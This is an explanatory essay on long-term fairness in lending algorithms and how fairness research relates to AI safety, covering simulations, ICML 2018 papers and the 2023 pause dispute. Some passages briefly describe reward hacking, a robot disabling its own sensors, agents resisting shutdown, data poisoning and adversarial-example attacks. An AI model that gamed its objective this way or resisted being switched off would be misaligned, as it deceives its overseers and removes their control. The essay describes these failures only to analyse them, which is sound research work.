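Equality of opportunity made little difference because it covers only the people who apply. The lender soon satisfied it and then behaved much like one that cared only about profit. Men started wealthier, so they applied four times as often as women and received four times as many loans per person. The share of women who got a loan in a given episode peaked at 5–7% and then fell to 1.8%. Under the versions of equality of opportunity that Palit and colleagues tried, 15–26% of each group never got a loan. Under equality of outcome with a penalty for the gap, almost everyone got a loan, and the lender kept about two-thirds of the maximum profit.

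Palit and colleagues conclude that this version of equality of outcome avoids the delayed harm that Liu and colleagues described. But borrowers in Eutopia lose nothing when they default, so lending too much can't make anyone poorer. The simulation shows that a rule can fail people who stop applying, but not whether equality of outcome would avoid the harm in the 2018 model.

The advantage of equality of outcome also depends on penalising the wealth gap between the two groups. When the lender instead tried to raise the groups' combined wealth, the final gap was 1,956, compared with 535 for the corresponding version of equality of opportunity. When it tried to raise the poorer group's wealth, the gap was 3,082, compared with 208. However, the figures for equality of opportunity varied widely between runs.

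### Scores and averages

Liu and colleagues measured a group's welfare by its average credit score. They pointed out that many of their results still hold if Δ(x) stands for some other change in well-being. But whether a particular policy does harm can depend on the measure. A default lowers a borrower's score by 150 points in their simulation but leaves a borrower's wealth unchanged in Eutopia. A policy of lending to almost everyone could therefore look harmful in the simulation and generous in Eutopia.

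An average also hides what happens to individuals. In the worked example from the 2018 model, lending to 40% of group A was best for the group and raised its average score by 12 points, but 8% of the group defaulted and lost 150 points each. Liu and colleagues left the variation within groups and the effects on individuals to future work. In Eutopia, the version of equality of opportunity with a wealth gap of only 208 still left about a quarter of the men and a sixth of the women without a single loan.

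### Outcomes that the lender can't see

A lender doesn't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid, which makes some fairness rules hard to check. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, May 2026) shows that a lender can appear fair on its own records while being very unfair. The clearest case is the true positive rate, which is always 100% in both groups if the lender counts only the people it accepted.

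In a lending simulation, three existing fairness methods that relied on records of accepted applicants left the groups' true positive rates 30 to 41 percentage points apart, compared with 38 points for a method that ignored fairness. The new method, SELLF, predicts the missing outcomes of refused applicants and estimates how wrong those predictions could be. It also accepts some applicants it is unsure about, so that the people it has data on are more like the people it refuses.

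SELLF reduced the gap to 3 points, but the lender earned much less. Starting with 1,000 units of money, it ended with about 1,246, compared with about 1,625 when it ignored fairness. Borrowers may also be harmed, since applicants whom the lender accepts partly to gather data can default and lose points.

The effect of a loan on the borrower is even harder to observe. Liu and colleagues assumed that Δ(x) was known. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), Weber, Metevier and colleagues developed ELF, a method that doesn't need this assumption. It uses records of past decisions and of what happened to people later, such as their savings rate two years after they applied for a loan.

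ELF uses part of the data to choose a candidate model and the rest to estimate what outcomes that model would have produced. The estimate gives more weight to past decisions that the candidate would make more often. For example, if the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 20% of the time and the candidate would approve them 60% of the time, each of those approvals counts three times. ELF then calculates how bad the delayed outcomes could plausibly be. If even those outcomes would meet the user's target, such as keeping a group's average savings at least as high as under the old model, ELF returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The user sets the acceptable risk of missing the target, for instance 10%.

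The guarantee requires the lender to have data on later outcomes and to know how likely the old model was to make each decision. The old model must also have had some chance of making any decision that the new one might make. A bank that has always used a strict cut-off has no data on loans below it, which is where a fairness rule would make it lend more. The world must also stay the same from when the records were made until the new model is in use. Weber and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic when outcomes take years to appear.

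They tested ELF on records of young people leaving foster care in the United States, with invented delayed outcomes. In 500 trials at each sample size, ELF never returned a model that missed the target for either black or white people. With 4,096 records, it returned a model 91% of the time. The existing fairness methods always missed the target for at least one group.

None of these papers reports a test on observed lending outcomes. The simulations often start from real people's data, but the researchers chose the rules for what happens to those people afterwards. *FairSense* (2025), which presents a tool for simulating long-term fairness, takes its rules from existing studies and describes its results as "what-if" analysis. It checks those results against earlier analyses, not against real borrowers' outcomes.

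Palit and colleagues explain why a real test is difficult. Ordinary credit datasets record what happened under one lending rule, so they can't show how people would have responded to another. An experiment would mean using rules that the researchers expected to do harm, which would be hard to defend ethically and could break fair-lending law. A lender that had changed its cut-offs for its own reasons and tracked applicants' finances before and after could provide at least a partial test.

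## How did this fairness research relate to AI safety?

In the 2018 lending model, a bank can follow a fairness rule exactly and still harm the people the rule was meant to help. AI safety researchers, who try to prevent AI systems from causing unintended harm, worry about similar failures in far more capable systems. Fairness and safety researchers have published at the same conferences and sometimes used the same methods, but they mostly work separately, and some have argued publicly about whose problem matters more.

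### The safety agenda in 2016

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues tried to turn general worries about AI into experiments that machine learning researchers could run. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from a badly chosen objective, careless training or other mistakes in design. They thought that discussing superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) was unnecessary and could lead to imprecise speculation. They illustrated five problems with an office-cleaning robot. Each problem has a rough counterpart in lending, though the paper does not draw the comparison.

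| Problem | Cleaning robot | Rough counterpart in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker | A bank maximises profit, ignoring what a default does to the borrower |
| Reward hacking | Covers up a mess instead of cleaning it | A bank equalises selection rates by making bad loans to a small group |
| Scalable oversight | Can only occasionally ask people if it threw out something they wanted | An auditor can count loans today but must wait years to see how borrowers fare |
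| Safe exploration | Tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | A lender accepts doubtful applicants to gather data, and some default |
| Robustness to distributional shift | Uses harsh factory cleaning materials in an office | A model trained on past applicants faces applicants who differ from them |

Amodei and colleagues treat fairness as related to safety but outside their agenda. In the introduction, they "strongly support" work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but describe their own subject as "another class of problem". Near the end, in "Related Problems in Safety", they list fairness alongside privacy, security, abuse, transparency and policy. They cite six papers on how to stop machine learning systems from discriminating, including the 2008 data-mining paper by Ruggieri and two colleagues, and expect a "fruitful intersection" with their own topics.

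### Three papers at ICML 2018

Two years later, in 2018, ICML gave its two best paper awards to "Delayed Impact" and a paper on computer security. One of the three runners-up was also about fairness.

The security paper deals with adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. Attackers usually find them by following the gradient, which shows how small changes to the image affect the classifier's error. Some defences make the gradient useless, so the standard attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, another leading conference, and found that seven relied on this effect. The researchers broke six of these completely and the seventh partially. Under attack, none of the six classified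 more than 9% of images correctly, compared with 47% for a defence that trained the classifier on adversarial examples. Progress since then has been slow. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper for ICML 2026 that Carlini co-wrote, describes robustness to small changes as still "largely unsolved".

Both winning papers therefore examined a protective measure that looked successful on the usual test and showed that it could fail at its purpose.

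The runner-up, *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018), is closer to "Delayed Impact" in subject. It studied a service that keeps retraining on its users' data. Ordinary training minimises the average loss (a measure of error), so a small group has little effect on the result. If the service works badly for that group, its members leave, the next version has less data about them, and it works even worse. In one simulation, two groups started with the same size and similar accuracy. Random fluctuations then gave one a slight advantage, and after 500 rounds almost no data came from the other.

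Their remedy is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), a method for making models hold up when the population changes. It chooses the model θ that minimises

max E_Q[ℓ(θ; Z)], over all populations Q with D(Q‖P) ≤ r,

where P is the observed population, ℓ is the loss on a user's data Z, and D measures how far Q is from P. The model must therefore do well on the worst population within distance r. If the smallest group makes up a share α of users, setting r = (1/α − 1)² guarantees that the worst-case loss is at least as high as that group's own loss. Reducing the worst case then protects the group, and nobody needs to know who belongs to it.

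In practice, the method gives no weight to users whose loss is below some threshold and extra weight to losses far above it. Suppose 90% of users belong to a majority and 10% to a minority. One model gives each majority user a loss of 5 and each minority user a loss of 40, for an average of 8.5. Another gives losses of 8 and 15, for an average of 8.7. The first model is better under ordinary training, which minimizes average loss. With a DRO threshold of 10, only the minority's losses count. They exceed the threshold by 30 in the first model and 5 in the second, so the second is better under DRO.

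Hashimoto and colleagues tested this on autocomplete systems trained on tweets in African-American and standard American English. They asked online workers to type tweets from one group or the other, rate the system and say whether they would keep using it. They then used 1,000 workers' answers to simulate how the two groups of users would grow or shrink. DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and its retention from 70% to 85%, while the majority's figures fell only slightly.

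They warned against using the method for loans, criminal justice or admissions, because the people with the highest losses may not be those who have suffered discrimination. They also noted a conflict with security. An attacker can plant bad data that looks like data from a neglected minority, and a method that gives extra weight to high losses will then give extra weight to the planted data.

The paper has two direct links to AI safety. Its opening example is a speech recogniser that fails on minority accents, and Amodei and colleagues had proposed accented speech as a test of robustness. It also acknowledges funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy. According to *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017), Open Philanthropy had recommended $1,337,600 over four years for research on AI safety and alignment by Liang, one of the paper's four authors. That grant probably funded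 the paper, which was one of the year's best-known on fairness.

### How far the overlap goes

The two fields are most alike in studying objectives that are poor proxies for what people want. A bank can equalise selection rates without helping group A, just as a robot can hide a mess without cleaning the office. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) covers unfair classifiers and misbehaving agents together largely for this reason. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, point out two other similarities. Transparency research in ethics and interpretability research in safety both try to explain what opaque models are doing, while accountability and scalable oversight both concern how people can supervise complex systems.

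Fairness and safety research match less closely on changing data. Amodei and colleagues formally describe distributional shift as a difference between the population a model is trained on and the one it is used on, without making the model a cause of that difference. In Hashimoto and colleagues' work, and in performative prediction, the model itself causes the change, a problem the 2016 safety agenda largely left out.

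Safety researchers have since found, as fairness researchers already knew well, that people can't agree on a definition of the goal. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the classifier gives the wrong label. But as Rando and colleagues explain, "harmful" output from a language model has no formal definition, so researchers often use another language model to judge it.

The comparison doesn't extend to the bank itself, which in the 2018 model is a formula that sets a cut-off for each group. It can't make plans, mislead an auditor or resist a regulator who changes the rules. Amodei and colleagues considered a robot that disables its own vision so that it won't find any messes, and they discussed research on agents that might stop people from switching them off. A theorem about outcome curves doesn't help control such agents. A perfectly obedient system could still cause all the harm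 described in "Delayed Impact", so better control over AI wouldn't be enough to make lending fair.

Researchers also disagreed about which systems are dangerous. Amodei and colleagues thought systems that only make recommendations to people typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm" compared with systems that control machinery. A credit score is a recommendation in this sense, and much of the work at FAT/ML started from the harm such scores can do.

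### Whose problems come first?

Some researchers see the two fields as rivals for attention. Baum (2016) quotes Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, who called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". On this view, money, talent and public attention are limited, and dealing with speculative risks first would leave already marginalised people, who bear most of the present harms, waiting for help. Some safety researchers, however, argue that the worst outcomes would be so extreme that present problems are small by comparison.

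Roytburg and Miller describe another complaint, that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to build into a model. The complaint doesn't fit the FAT/ML papers very well. Benthall objected that the researchers at the first FAT* had turned ethics into mathematics too readily.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argue that the two sets of concerns are connected. Policies and collaborations set up now could shape how society handles more advanced AI, so researchers worried about the distant future have reason to care about present problems. Those working on present problems could in turn use long-term researchers' forecasts and contingency planning.

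In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) object that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four things: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are and how extreme they might be. This can lead people to misunderstand each other's arguments. For example, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence with a survey in which experts did not expect it soon, though Bostrom's argument didn't depend on its coming soon.

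The labels can also lead people to overlook whole subjects. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of whether injustices from current algorithms could have lasting and irreversible effects on inequality, which is a question about both present technology and the distant future. Long-term fairness research studies questions of this kind. However, clearer labels can't settle how to divide a limited budget, and Prunkl and Whittlestone accept that some of the disagreements are fundamental.

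### The dispute over a pause

The argument became much more public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed it, according to a New York Times report quoted in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. *Ethicists fire back at ‘AI Pause’ letter* reports that the letter named "loss of control of our civilization" as one of the dangers.

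Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied within days. They had written "Stochastic Parrots", a critique of large language models from the 2021 FAccT conference. In their *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and result from the actions of the people and companies that deploy it. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

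FAccT issued its own statement that June, during its annual meeting in Chicago. By then, leading AI researchers and executives had also signed a one-sentence warning about the risk of extinction. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* contrasted FAccT's focus on current harms with both earlier texts. But FAccT criticises neither text in its statement. It welcomes "growing calls" to develop AI in the public interest, mentions algorithms that wrongly deny people healthcare, and urges policymakers to use the tools that researchers already have for designing, auditing or resisting AI systems.

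FAccT's executive committee and more than 250 other people signed. They included Gebru, Buolamwini, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian, as well as researchers known for AI safety work, such as David Krueger, Andrew Critch and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Christian also signed. At least some people in AI safety evidently saw no conflict between the two causes.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used an experiment with 10,800 people to test whether talk of extinction distracts the public from AI's present harms. According to the University of Zurich, where Gilardi works, participants were still aware of present threats after reading warnings of catastrophe. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this result as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

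That goes too far. The experiment is good evidence against the claim about public opinion, but critics also worry about what funders support and what researchers choose to study, which a survey of the public can't settle.

### Measuring the divide

Roytburg and Miller measured how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, including ICML (except ICML 2025) and FAccT. They used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Classified by keyword, 2,874 were only about safety, 2,959 only about ethics and 609 about both.

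They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same field. The figure was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. The overall figure is higher than both because a collaboration between the two fields lowers both fields' percentages but is counted only once in the total.

This calculation works only if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics or between the two. But just over half the authors in the network (2,328 of 4,564) had published on both subjects or written mixed papers. Roytburg and Miller seem to have left these authors out of the 83.1% or assigned each of them to one side. Either way, the figure probably makes the divide look sharper than it is.

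They also emphasise that a few people connect the two fields, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the network's overall shape rather than the divide between the fields. A more convincing result is that chains of up to five collaborations connect only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

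*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), by Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, examines how AI safety and AI ethics papers discuss each other's field, which co-authorship doesn't show. It classes 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, and 75% of ethics papers never mention safety. Among ethics papers that do, 5.5% attack the other field directly, compared with 0.9% of safety papers that mention ethics. Those attacks appear in only about 1.4% of all ethics papers, so ethics papers are far more likely to leave safety out than to show the open hostility of 2023.

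The same two researchers had earlier questioned whether safety is mainly about existential risk. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, found mostly through a search that ended in November 2023, and sorted them into eight types of risk. The most common type was errors caused by noisy or unusual data, and few papers dealt directly with human extinction. However, the search terms included "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, and the review left out online forums where some safety researchers do much of their writing. Both choices favour its conclusion that the field is broad, yet discrimination is not one of the eight types.

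More recent figures suggest that safety has become the larger subject. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), safety papers grew from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers over six years and overtook ethics papers. This doesn't show that safety took researchers away from ethics, since both could have grown. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes a focus on the experiences of affected communities as distinctive of AI ethics. *Whose Safety?* offers some evidence for this contrast, finding that none of the 2,182 safety papers it covers names Black or African-diaspora communities. Counting named groups is a narrow test, though, because a method can help people its inventors never mention. Hashimoto and colleagues designed their method to work without knowing who belonged to which group, but they still checked whether it helped people writing in African-American English.
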